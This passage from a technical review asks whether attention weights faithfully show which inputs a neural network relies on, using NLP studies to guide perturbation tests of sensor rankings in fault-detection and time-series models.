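| Simple, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, from recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, from adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversary's weights on every task except anemia, where those weights also differed least from the original ones. On both review tasks, the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights.

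This is good evidence that ordinary training directs attention to informative words, but weaker evidence about what the recurrent network relies on. The adversary could classify reviews while attending to uninformative words because its encoder had copied information into those words' vectors. The simple network has no such encoder, so the same weights failed there. The test therefore indicates where the information is in the text. An equivalent test in fault detection would provide evidence about which sensors carry information about the fault, not which ones a network used.

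By the end of 2019, nobody had refuted the low correlations or the advantage of simple encoders. Wiegreffe and Pinter had shown that learned attention weights are far from arbitrary, but they agreed that the adversarial results should make anyone looking for the one true explanation of a prediction cautious.

### What later tests added

Tutek and Šnajder reproduced the adversary experiment in 2020 but found it hard to interpret. The adversary learns to copy the base model's predictions, including its mistakes, so it may rely on the same patterns in the data and end up with similar weights. Also, without a list of plausible explanations, researchers can't tell whether very different weights are a reasonable alternative explanation or a misleading one.

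The type of task also matters. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the adversary method to question answering and to inference about pairs of sentences, where it failed to produce different weights. Attention may be more constrained in these tasks, or the method may only have needed further tuning.

The experiments from 2019 mostly measured how much a word mattered and not whether it supported the prediction. The 2022 removal test by Liu, Li and colleagues addresses this gap, and the figures in the previous section came from only three of their data sets. Averaged over all their data sets, the failure rates (how often the top-ranked token had the opposite effect to the one its score implied) were as follows:

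| Score | Recurrent and convolutional models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 47% |
| Raw attention | 31% | 45% |
| Attention × gradient | 7% | 29% |

In Transformers, raw attention was hardly better than random scores at identifying an input that supported the prediction. It did contain some information about the size of the inputs' effects, with an average rank correlation of 0.36, compared with 0 for random scores. A variant that combines weights and gradients across all layers reduced the Transformer failure rate to 21 percent, while attention rollout, which uses no gradients, left it at 43 percent. In the other models, almost every method failed more often as the researchers added layers.

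### Training networks to have more faithful attention

If mixing by the encoder causes the problem, designers could try to limit it. Tutek and Šnajder proposed several ways to make each word's vector retain information about that word. One adds the original word vector to the encoder's output, another penalizes the distance between the two, and a third also trains the network to fill in missing words. They argue that a model is better for interpretation if changing its attention weights easily changes its decisions, because fewer alternative explanations then fit the same decision. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020) takes nearly the opposite approach and trains the network on the small changes to its attention scores that would harm its predictions most. This should make predictions less sensitive to the weights, which may improve accuracy but would count against attention in Jain and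 Wallace's tests.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, gave each word in the vocabulary a learned score that doesn't depend on context and multiplied the word's contribution by that score. They then deleted words in order of importance until the predicted class changed. When they ranked words by attention times gradient, the average share they had to delete fell from 44 to 20 percent for one type of recurrent network and from 52 to 29 percent for BERT. Classification performance stayed about the same.

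Raw attention weights improved much less. For the same recurrent network, the share fell only from 56 to 48 percent, and for a simple network that already processed words separately, it rose from 41 to 43 percent. Deleting the word with the largest raw weight changed fewer decisions than before in every type of network except BERT. Most of the improvement was therefore in a ranking that also needs gradients, and a plot of the improved network's attention weights could still be misleading.

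### Combining attention with gradients and Shapley values

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, used attention as one ingredient of an importance score. They multiplied each attention weight in BERT by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero, and averaged the results over all layers and heads. They then turned the resulting table into word scores with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among players according to what each adds to every possible group:

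$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{N} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of *N* words, *S* is a group that doesn't include word *i*, and *v* is the value of a group. In the most successful version, the value of a group is the sum of the gradient-weighted attention that the classification token gives its members. A word then adds the same amount to any group it joins, so its Shapley value is its own gradient-weighted attention. The Shapley calculation therefore doesn't change the ranking, and any improvement over raw attention comes from the gradients.

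Eggen and colleagues masked the highest-ranked words and measured how much the model's output for its original class fell on average. A larger fall means the model relied more on those words. They compared their scores with those of SHAP, the framework that includes KernelSHAP.

| Ranking | Sentences from reviews | Full reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Raw attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
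| The same attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Raw attention did clearly better than chance but much worse than the other two methods. Attention times gradient was competitive with SHAP and needed only one forward and one backward pass through the network. SHAP did better on full reviews in a complementary test, which keeps only the top-ranked words and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

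The study also supports scoring tokens by the classification token's row when the classifier reads that token. When Eggen and colleagues scored words by that row, the fall on full reviews was 0.133 with raw weights and 0.236 with gradients. When they used the attention between words instead, the fall was smaller, at 0.106 and 0.125.

These tests mask words and leave the trained network unchanged. Eggen and colleagues are more skeptical of experiments that alter attention weights directly, because the altered network may behave in ways that no trained network would. Wiegreffe and Pinter raise essentially the same objection, which also applies to setting weights to zero.

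### Fake speech and a stable attention map

*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, July 2026) comes closer to sensor data. It examines a fake-speech detector that has to recognize both replayed recordings and synthetic voices. Six groups of acoustic measurements attend to 13 layers of a large speech network, giving a 6 by 13 table of weights. The classifier also receives the average of the 13 layers without attention.

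Won removed one layer at a time from the attention calculation and measured the increase in the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector's miss rate equals its false alarm rate. For replayed speech, removing layers with more attention tended to increase the error rate more (rank correlation +0.62, p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was not significant (−0.28, p = 0.35).

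The attention map did not reveal this difference. Across 200 random resamplings of the recordings, the average correlation between maps was 0.99, and the same entry was always the largest. This kind of stability, which authors sometimes cite as reassurance, shows only that the network computes similar weights for similar data. Won trained the detector with a single seed, so the map might change with retraining.

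Removing the whole attention branch gives a possible explanation. The error rate rose from 2.00 to 2.76 percent for replayed speech but fell from 2.19 to 1.52 percent for synthetic speech. Won concludes that attention is faithful where the branch contributes to the decision and is otherwise a by-product unrelated to it. The second half of that conclusion goes too far, because removing a branch that had no influence on decisions about synthetic speech would have left that error rate unchanged. The detector evidently relied on the branch for synthetic speech and made more errors because of it. A heavily attended layer could therefore strongly influence the output, yet removing it might not increase errors. Measuring the change in the detector's output as well as in its error rate would distinguish how much the detector relies on a layer from whether that layer improves its accuracy.

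The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only thirteen layers. The usual approximation gives 95 percent intervals of about 0.1 to 0.9 for replayed speech and −0.7 to 0.3 for synthetic speech. Won points out that neighboring layers contain overlapping information, so removing one layer at a time may understate each layer's importance and hide a real relationship for synthetic speech.

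### What transfers to sensor data

The number of channels in a typical sensor network is closer to Won's 13 layers than to the 179 words of a movie review. Having fewer tokens leaves less room for alternative weights, so the most dramatic adversarial results may not apply to sensor networks. But having few tokens doesn't guarantee that individual weights matter. Serrano and Smith's texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences, and removing the most attended sentence still rarely changed the decision. The same redundancy is likely when a fault disturbs many sensors. The diabetes task suggests that the opposite may be true when only one channel responds to a fault. A network that detects the fault has to use that channel, so its attention weights may be harder to replace.

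Having few sensors also changes how to read the statistics. If two rankings of 179 words were unrelated, τ would fall outside ±0.1 about one time in twenty. For 14 sensors, the equivalent threshold is about ±0.4, which is as high as most of the correlations Jain and Wallace found for recurrent networks. Adding more windows helps less than adding more texts, because the same 14 sensors appear every time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can also be small when the ranking changes. Swapping the pump network's weights of 0.64 and 0.36 would reverse its ranking, but the divergence would be only 0.04. A study of sensor rankings should therefore report changes in order too.

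The advantage of simple encoders probably transfers to fault detection, since it depends on how the network mixes its inputs. A network that processes each channel separately before weighting it, as the pump network does, resembles the averaging encoder. The chemical-plant classifier of Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues applies its second attention layer after a recurrent network has combined the channels, so those weights have the same problem as attention weights over words in a recurrent network.

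Strong correlation between sensors causes a different problem, which processing them separately cannot fix. The cooling valve's readings already reflect the reactor temperature before any network processes them, so even a faithful weight on the valve may not show where the fault began. Correlation also makes leave-one-out scores a less reliable standard for judging attention weights. If two flow sensors are near-duplicates and a network uses both, removing either one may barely change the output, and large attention weights on them would wrongly look unfaithful.

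The most obvious loss is the reader's ability to check the result. Anyone can see that "waste" is a better reason than "was" for calling a review negative. Readers can't immediately judge whether a large weight on the percentage of F in the purge gas makes sense, and even an engineer may be unable to tell a mistake from a real pattern that nobody had noticed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's transfer test could partly fill this gap because it requires no human judgment, but it would need adapting. Their simple network applies the same parameters to every word, so it can't undo bad weights. A sensor network usually has separate parameters for each channel, so it could compensate for a weight that stays the same in every window by scaling that channel up or down. The context-free word scores of Chrysostomou and Aletras have the same limitation, because each channel's own parameters could already learn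 whatever a fixed score for that sensor would add. Comparing equal weights with learned ones and repeating the training with several seeds require no such adaptation.

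## How to test a sensor ranking by removing or altering channels

If a network relies on the channels that its attention weights rank highest, removing those channels should harm its fault detection more than removing others. Researchers can test this without asking an engineer whether the ranking looks sensible. The main difficulty is that most networks can't run with a channel missing, so researchers have to substitute other data, and their choice of substitute can change the result.

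### The procedure

1. Divide the recordings into three sets: one to train the network, one to compute the ranking and one to test it. Keep all the windows from one occurrence of a fault in the same set.
2. Compute the ranking on the second set and fix it, including the choice of layer and the rule for combining heads, tokens and windows.
3. On the third set, remove channels one after another, highest ranked first, without putting any back. Then start again with the lowest ranked, and then use many random orders.
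4. After each removal, record the detection quality and how far the network's output has moved, and plot both against the number of channels removed.
5. Do this separately for each fault type, and repeat it for several networks that differ only in their random seed, each with its own ranking.

Fixing the ranking in advance matters because attention weights can be turned into one score per channel in many ways. An author who tried ten and reported the one with the best curve would be reporting a result partly due to luck. Recording the model's output as well as its quality helps in cases like Won's fake-speech detector, where removing the attention branch changed decisions about synthetic speech but made them more accurate.

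Windows from the same fault are not independent evidence. *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* (Ali, Sadykov and colleagues, 2026) forecasts bursts of solar protons from spacecraft measurements. One burst could supply up to 12 overlapping positive windows, and three of the seven test periods contained only two distinct bursts. A fault detector tested on hundreds of windows from two faults has the same problem, and its results could easily change if a third fault were added.

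### Deletion and insertion curves

The plot of highest-first removals is a deletion curve. *RISE* (2018), which explains image classifiers, scores a ranking by the area under this curve. A good ranking makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area is better. If $Q_k$ is the detection quality after removing *k* of *N* channels, the area is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{Q_{k-1}+Q_k}{2}$$

This invented example has four channels. Quality is the average of the share of faulty windows the network flags and the share of normal windows it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.50.

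| Order of removal | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Random (average) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Lowest first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

An insertion curve starts with every channel replaced and restores them, highest ranked first, so a larger area under the curve is better. If the replacement values are the same, this is the curve from removing the lowest-ranked channels first, read from right to left, because restoring the top three channels leaves the same input as removing all the others. Removing channels in both orders therefore gives both the deletion and insertion curves.

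One ranking can score better than another on deletion but worse on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), also on images, prefers deletion because it tests the model close to a real input, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. *TimeREISE* (2022), an explanation method for time series, starts insertion from a sample made only of mean values and reports that the noisy scores of gradient-based methods are better suited to insertion than to deletion. With 52 channels, an insertion curve begins with a window that contains no real readings. The first few steps of the deletion curve, which remove the highest-ranked channels, are usually the most trustworthy part of either curve.

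A good ranking should score better than most random orders, not just better than their average. With few channels, even a perfect result is weak evidence because a random order could easily match it by chance. Four channels have only 24 possible orders, and the pump's two accelerometers have only two.

### Rank correlation and top-k overlap

Removing each channel on its own, and then restoring it, gives every channel an ablation score to compare with its attention weight. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree:

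$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_c d_c^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference between channel *c*'s two ranks, and the formula holds when there are no ties. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With 14 channels, two unrelated rankings have a one-in-twenty chance of a correlation beyond about ±0.54.

Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest-ranked channels that two rankings have in common. Unrelated rankings of *N* channels have an average overlap of *k*/*N*, which is about 10 percent for the top five of 52 channels. If two rankings of five channels differ only in the order of the first two, their rank correlation is 0.9 but their top-1 overlap is zero, which would matter to an engineer who has time to inspect only one sensor.

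### Occlusion and Integrated Gradients as rivals

An attention ranking can beat random orders and still be much worse than another ranking of the same network. Two common alternatives are occlusion and Integrated Gradients. Occlusion replaces one channel and takes the change in the output *F* as its importance:

$$O_c = F(x) - F(x \text{ with channel } c \text{ replaced})$$

Occlusion has a built-in advantage if it replaces channels in the same way as the deletion test, because the first step of a deletion curve is itself an occlusion. The test is therefore worth repeating with a different replacement.

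Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients to correct a weakness of plain gradients. Suppose a fault score rises with a reading from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1 however high the reading goes. At a reading of 2, the gradient is zero, although the reading is the whole reason for the high score. Integrated Gradients instead adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input. For a channel with several time steps, the contributions add up to

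$$\text{IG}_c = \sum_t (x_{t,c} - x'_{t,c}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,c}}\, da$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, this gives the reading a contribution of 1. The channels' contributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so a window of normal operation would be a natural choice for a fault detector. The method typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per window.

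These mathematical properties do not make Integrated Gradients the correct standard for judging attention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out the method, but each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where it disagrees with Shapley values. The output is the lower of two readings, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first reading, while Shapley values divide it equally because the output stays at zero until both readings are present. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

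### What to put in a removed channel's place

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 existing explanation methods all simulate the removal of inputs. The methods differ in how they remove an input, which aspect of the model's behavior they measure, and how they turn the results into scores. For sensor channels, the main ways of removing an input answer different questions:

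| Replacement | What the result measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The effect of a reading of zero | Zero may itself look like a fault |
| Training mean | The effect of this window's departure from the average | A perfectly flat signal may look like a fault |
| The same channel's recording from another window | The effect of separating the channel from the fault and from the other channels | Creates impossible combinations |
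| A sample that fits the other channels | The effect of what the channel adds to the others | Hides reliance on a duplicated channel |
| A mask inside the attention layers | The effect of having no access to the channel | Requires a network trained with masks |

The Tennessee Eastman reactor normally runs at about 120 °C, so replacing its raw temperature reading with zero would look like a severe fault. Most researchers standardize their data first, so zero equals the training mean. That value is less extreme, but a channel held at its mean no longer fluctuates. For the cooling-water valve, this could resemble Fault 14, in which the valve sticks.

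Replacing a channel with its mean is safer if the training data also used the mean to fill gaps. Ali and colleagues filled long gaps in their recordings with the training mean and added a flag for each instrument, so that the model could distinguish an outage from a quiet period. One instrument was missing 18 percent of its record, so setting its channels to the mean and its flag to "unavailable" would imitate outages in the training data.

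Replacement values can also come from the channel's own recent past. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) blurs a signal or replaces each reading with a moving average of its neighbors. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) carries the previous reading forward. Both approaches are suited to finding when something important happened, but they don't remove a whole channel. In Fault 4, a moving average taken after the cooling valve had moved would still contain the valve's new position, and the network would lose only the small fluctuations around it.

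### Shuffling whole recordings

Ali and colleagues removed a channel by giving each window that channel's complete recording from another, randomly chosen window. Shuffling individual readings would have produced a jagged signal unlike any real one, whereas this keeps the channel's own course over time realistic. For a channel or group of channels *g*, they calculated

$$\text{Imp}(g) = \underset{k}{\text{median}}\;\frac{s_k - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} s_k^{(g,r)}}{s_k}$$

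Here $s_k$ is the model's skill in test period *k*, measured as the share of positive windows it catches minus the share of quiet windows in which it raises a false alarm. The second term in the numerator is the average skill after *R* = 5 shuffles. In their Transformer, shuffling the lowest-energy electron channel reduced skill by a median of 13 percent, twice as much as shuffling any other channel.

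They chose this method over attention weights, which they describe as "not a direct measure of predictive contribution". Each token in their Transformer combines all the channels at one time step, so they could not have ranked the channels by attention weight anyway.

When faults are rare, shuffling mostly tests whether the network misses them. Positive windows made up between 0.7 and 8.9 percent of the solar data, so a positive window nearly always received a quiet recording. In a fault data set with equal numbers of 20 fault types, a window would often receive the signature of another fault. The same channel could therefore score differently in the two data sets even if the network were the same.

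### Inputs the network has never seen

Shuffling one channel at a time can create impossible combinations of values. In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men. In the Tennessee Eastman data, shuffling the separator level would pair high levels with drain-valve positions that never occur alongside them. The network then has to extrapolate, so a large change in its output may be poor evidence of how it treats real windows.

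Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known formula with ten inputs, five of which had the same coefficient. When all the inputs were independent, shuffling ranked those five equally. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, neural networks and random forests ranked that pair above the other three, and frequently above an input with a larger coefficient. A linear model kept the correct order. In a simpler simulation, they trained 100 neural networks on the same kind of data, and their predictions varied much more away from the data than within it. Running the test on several seeds would help reveal such effects.

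The size of the problem depends on the model. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) used a regression model with interactions to predict house prices. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, the tax variable had a SHAP value of 448 because the calculation included impossible houses. In a neural network trained on the same data, unrestricted shuffling made one variable's importance about four times as high as restricted shuffling did, but the leading variables were the same.

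Sampling a channel from its conditional distribution, meaning the values it could plausibly take given the other channels, avoids most impossible combinations. For a linear model with coefficient $\beta_c$ and squared error, the two kinds of importance are

$$\text{shuffled: } 2\beta_c^2\,\text{Var}(x_c) \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } 2\beta_c^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(x_c \mid \text{other channels})\big]$$

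Borgonovo and colleagues calculated both for Hooker and Mentch's formula. With a correlation of 0.9, the conditional importance of each correlated input was 0.033, compared with 0.167 when the inputs were independent. The coefficient was 1 in both cases, but each input added less information to the other when they were correlated.

Conditional sampling can miss a channel on which the network depends completely. If a network reads only the separator level, and the drain valve reading is an exact copy of it, the level sampled given the valve reading will equal the real one and the output will not change. Shapley values based on conditional sampling can also credit a channel that the network never reads. In this example, the level can be inferred exactly from the valve, so each channel gets half the credit.

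Covert and colleagues argue that conditional sampling is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. But for an operator who needs to know which instrument triggered an alarm, it is wrong to credit a valve that the network does not read. Ordinary shuffling would give that valve zero importance, although it creates impossible inputs. Reporting both results is more informative than choosing one, because a channel whose importance is high when shuffled and low when sampled conditionally is probably one that the network uses but that other channels could replace.

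The conditional distribution must also be estimated. Tonekaboni and colleagues do this by training a second, recurrent network to generate plausible readings from past data and the remaining channels. A generator trained mostly on normal operation might fill in poor values during a fault, which is when the ranking matters.

### Masking a channel inside the network

A network trained to work without some of its channels needs no replacement values. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) built such a model to forecast electricity demand. To remove an input, they set its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, its weight is exactly zero and the other weights still sum to one. During training, they masked each group of inputs half the time, so the model learned to forecast from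 many subsets. Its forecast error was only about 1 percent higher than that of an ordinary Transformer.

To remove a channel's information, a researcher has to mask the channel before the network mixes it with the others. Serrano and Smith set weights to zero in the final attention layer, which left in place any information the encoder had already copied into other tokens. In a network with one token per channel, a skip connection can also carry the masked channel's own token to the classifier, so the researcher would have to remove that token from the final average as well.

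Hertel and colleagues argue that their explanations are true both to the model and to the data, because a model trained with masks learns to use any of several correlated inputs. On artificial data with known importance scores, their method's scores were close to correct but underestimated the effect of the month. But masked training changes what the network relies on. On real data, the masked model relied most on past demand, while explanations of the ordinary Transformer emphasized the hour and the day of the week. The explanation methods also differed, so the training may not account for all of this difference. Either way, results from a specially trained model are not evidence about a detector already installed in a plant. Masking that detector could make it behave arbitrarily, as Hertel and colleagues warn for any model trained without masks.

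### Removing channels and retraining

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to remove the top channels from both the training and test data and train a new network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call this remove and retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image of a large collection. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent, but networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.5 percent. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images rather than from missing information.

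They also tested deliberately bad rankings on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative. When they removed the uninformative inputs first and did not retrain the model, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until 75 percent of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones remained to be removed.

However, retraining produces a different network. Suppose a detector uses one of two identical flow sensors and ignores the other. If the first sensor is removed, a new network can learn to use the second and perform just as well, although the original detector would have failed. *GANMEX* (2020), on image explanations, similarly argues that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the data set more than it measures a particular model. Retraining is therefore a good test of which sensors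 a plant can do without, but it doesn't reliably show why an existing detector raised an alarm.

A ranking can score better without containing more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with an example that has two inputs, only one of which determines the label. A ranking that always puts that input first gets the best possible score, even if it contains no information about the model. In experiments on images, they blurred importance maps without using the model or the data. The blurred maps had better average ROAR scores than the originals in 74 to 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the filter.

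If the researcher ranks the sensors separately for each fault type and blanks out different channels for each, the new network can learn to identify the fault from which channels are blank. Removing the same channels from every window avoids this.

### When either of two sensors is enough

Removing one sensor at a time and checking only the alarm can make important sensors appear irrelevant. Suppose a detector calculates a fault score of $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ from two sensors and raises an alarm at 0.4 or above. If both sensors read 1, the score is 1.0. Replacing either reading with zero lowers the score to 0.5, and the alarm stays on. Replacing both lowers it to zero, and the alarm stops.

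If the threshold is 0.8 instead, losing either sensor stops the alarm. The table counts a stopped alarm as a loss of 1.

| Threshold | Loss without sensor 1 | Loss without sensor 2 | Loss without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A sensor's Shapley value averages its effect over all the orders in which the sensors could be added. The alarm turns on when the first sensor is added at the lower threshold and when the second is added at the higher one, and that sensor gets all the credit. Each sensor comes first in half of the orders, so it gets half the credit at either threshold. Shapley values correctly show that both sensors matter, but not whether one is a backup for the other or the detector needs both. Comparing the alarm after single removals and after group removal distinguishes these cases. The change in score doesn't,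 because removing either sensor lowers the score by 0.5 at both thresholds. The score is still worth recording along with the alarm, because at the lower threshold, removing one sensor changes the score but not the alarm.

The solar proton data probably contain this kind of redundancy. The losses from shuffling each channel separately added up to only 23 percent of the Transformer's skill and 15 percent of a random forest's. Shuffling the leading channel caused no measurable loss in 25 to 32 percent of the tests. Ali and colleagues conclude that other channels can compensate. Their formula also works for groups, applying the same shuffle to every channel in a group to keep the channels consistent with each other. However, they ran it only on single channels, so they point out that the amount of redundancy is unknown.

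Testing every subset of channels is impossible for a large plant, since 52 channels have about 4.5 quadrillion subsets. Researchers can reduce this number by grouping channels that are strongly correlated in normal operation or belong to the same equipment, such as a flow and its valve. Hertel and colleagues reduced their inputs to 13 groups on the real data, which left 8,192 subsets, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values in 0.6 seconds per forecast.

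Grouping also keeps duplicate sensors from ranking too low because they share credit. If any one of three identical sensors is enough to trigger an alarm, each has a Shapley value of only one third, and a less useful sensor with no duplicate could rank above all of them. Owen values, which Hertel and colleagues used for past demand, first divide the credit between groups and then within each group.

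### Controls

One control is an untrained network with the same design. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gradually replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting from the output layer. Maps from plain gradients changed considerably, but those from Guided Backpropagation barely changed, even after all the learned weights had been replaced. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that stays the same after this training cannot explain how the network connects inputs to the correct labels.

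The equivalent test for sensors uses rank correlation to compare the attention rankings from a trained network, an untrained network and a network trained on shuffled fault labels. The first attention layer in Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues' network would probably fail this test, because it learns only a scale factor.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the data and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. The test could also mislead on sensor data in which one channel responds far more strongly than the rest. A trained and an untrained network might both rank that channel first, even if the trained network does rely on it.

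Adebayo and colleagues also showed that some popular saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. A similar control for sensors is to rank channels by how far each one departs from its normal level during the fault. If this ranking's deletion curve is as good as the attention ranking's, the attention weights have added nothing beyond what a simple calculation on the data provides.

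Repeating the test with different seeds helps show whether a result comes from the model's design or from chance in training. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every ranking method and level of removal. Ali and colleagues trained their models with 30 seeds but calculated channel importance for only the first, so their importance scores may vary more than they report. If the ranking changes between seeds but each ranking passes the test on its own network, the attention weights may be faithful to networks that have learned to use different channels.

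The last control is to add random noise about as large as each sensor's measurement error. If the ranking changes while the output stays the same, the ranking is too fragile to guide an inspection. A stable ranking can still be unfaithful, as Won's nearly constant attention map showed.

### What a pass and a fail allow an author to claim

A ranking passes if removing its top channels harms detection clearly more than removing channels in most random orders, and more than removing the channels that depart furthest from normal. This must hold across several seeds and at least two kinds of replacement. A pass supports the conclusion that the tested networks depend on those channels to detect the tested faults, but it does not identify the root cause. In Fault 4, for example, the deletion curve could correctly show that a network depends on the cooling valve, even though the valve is working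 properly.

If an attention ranking fails the test, the interpretation depends on how other rankings perform. If occlusion or Integrated Gradients passes on the same network, the attention ranking is a poor guide to that network. If every ranking does about as well as a random order, many channels may contain the same evidence, and the next step is to remove channels in groups. If a ranking fails with shuffled recordings but passes with conditional samples, the shuffling may have caused the failure by creating impossible inputs, although the two replacements also measure different things.

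Many results will probably fall in between, with a large drop in performance after the first one or two removals and no advantage over random orders after that. Such a result would support naming the top one or two channels as important to the network, but not publishing an order for the other 50.

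## Results of perturbation tests on sensor and time-series models

Researchers have rarely run perturbation tests on networks that process sensor data, and they have directly tested attention rankings in fault detectors even less often. Kim and colleagues, Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues, and Kuiper and colleagues all interpreted attention weights as sensor importance without removing any sensors. Five studies from 2026 come closer. Two concern faults in real equipment (light aircraft and the power supplies of a particle accelerator), and the others concern engine wear, hospital patients and road traffic. None of the five ranks a fault detector's sensors by attention alone and then removes them in that order.

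### Deleting readings from turbofan engines

C-MAPSS is a NASA simulation of turbofan engines wearing out, and researchers widely use its data to test predictions of remaining useful life (RUL). In its simplest subset, the engines run under one operating condition and only the high-pressure compressor wears. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* compares three importance scores on 40 test engines from this subset. The input for each engine is its last 30 operating cycles, and the researchers scored every cell, meaning one sensor's reading in one cycle. They set the top-scoring 20 percent of cells to zero, the training average after standardization, and measured how much the predicted life changed. In the reverse test, they started from a window of zeros, inserted only the top-scoring 20 percent, and measured how far the prediction was from the original.

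| Score | Network | Change after deletion (cycles) | Remaining distance after insertion (cycles) | Rank correlation under noise | Rank correlation between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Recurrent | 35.8 | 11.7 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | Recurrent | 35.3 | 10.7 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | Transformer | 12.6 | 39.1 | 0.98 | Not tested |

Attention looks much less faithful than the other two scores, but it came from a different network, so the table compares networks as well as scores. The two networks had similar typical errors (16.1 cycles for the Transformer and 15.5 for the recurrent network), but the Transformer did much worse on the benchmark's official score, which penalizes late predictions more heavily (807 against 436, where lower is better). If the Transformer reacts less to zeroed inputs, its prediction would move less whichever score selected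 them. Running occlusion and Integrated Gradients on the Transformer too would have shown whether the difference came from the score or the network.

The attention scores are also identical across sensors, because the researchers took the weights that the last time step gives to all 30 steps and copied each one to every sensor. The top 20 percent of cells are therefore always six complete time steps, including readings from sensors that may contain no information about wear. With Integrated Gradients, the same number of deletions can be concentrated on the most useful sensors throughout the window. A fairer comparison would sum the Integrated Gradients scores at each time step, delete the six highest-scoring steps, and compare the result with deleting the six steps with the highest attention weights in the same network.

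The researchers conclude that attention weights "should not be used to name a sensor". This is correct for this network because its tokens are time steps rather than sensors, and it would be correct even if deletion had moved the prediction by 36 cycles. The result is not evidence for or against using attention weights to name a sensor in networks with one token per sensor.

It is also hard to tell whether 12.6 cycles is a poor result, because the researchers did not delete random cells or time steps for comparison. The other two scores had an advantage because they used the same replacement value as the test, zero.

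The study repeats the deletion test for the recurrent network on two harder subsets with six operating conditions, using 20 engines from each. The prediction moved by 61 and 52 cycles with occlusion, and by 42 and 35 with Integrated Gradients. The researchers note that these changes are far larger than the attention result, but they trained no Transformer on these subsets. Zero is also a less natural replacement value here. If readings settle around a different level in each condition, the overall average that zero represents may match none of them, so part of the larger change could come from unfamiliar inputs.

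### Noise and retraining

All three scores barely changed when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the standardized readings. The attention scores were as stable as the others, so this test could not have revealed the large differences in the deletion results. Retraining was a harder test, since the cell rankings from two recurrent networks that differed only in their random seed had a correlation of about 0.6. An engineer who retrained the model could therefore get a noticeably different map for the same engine.

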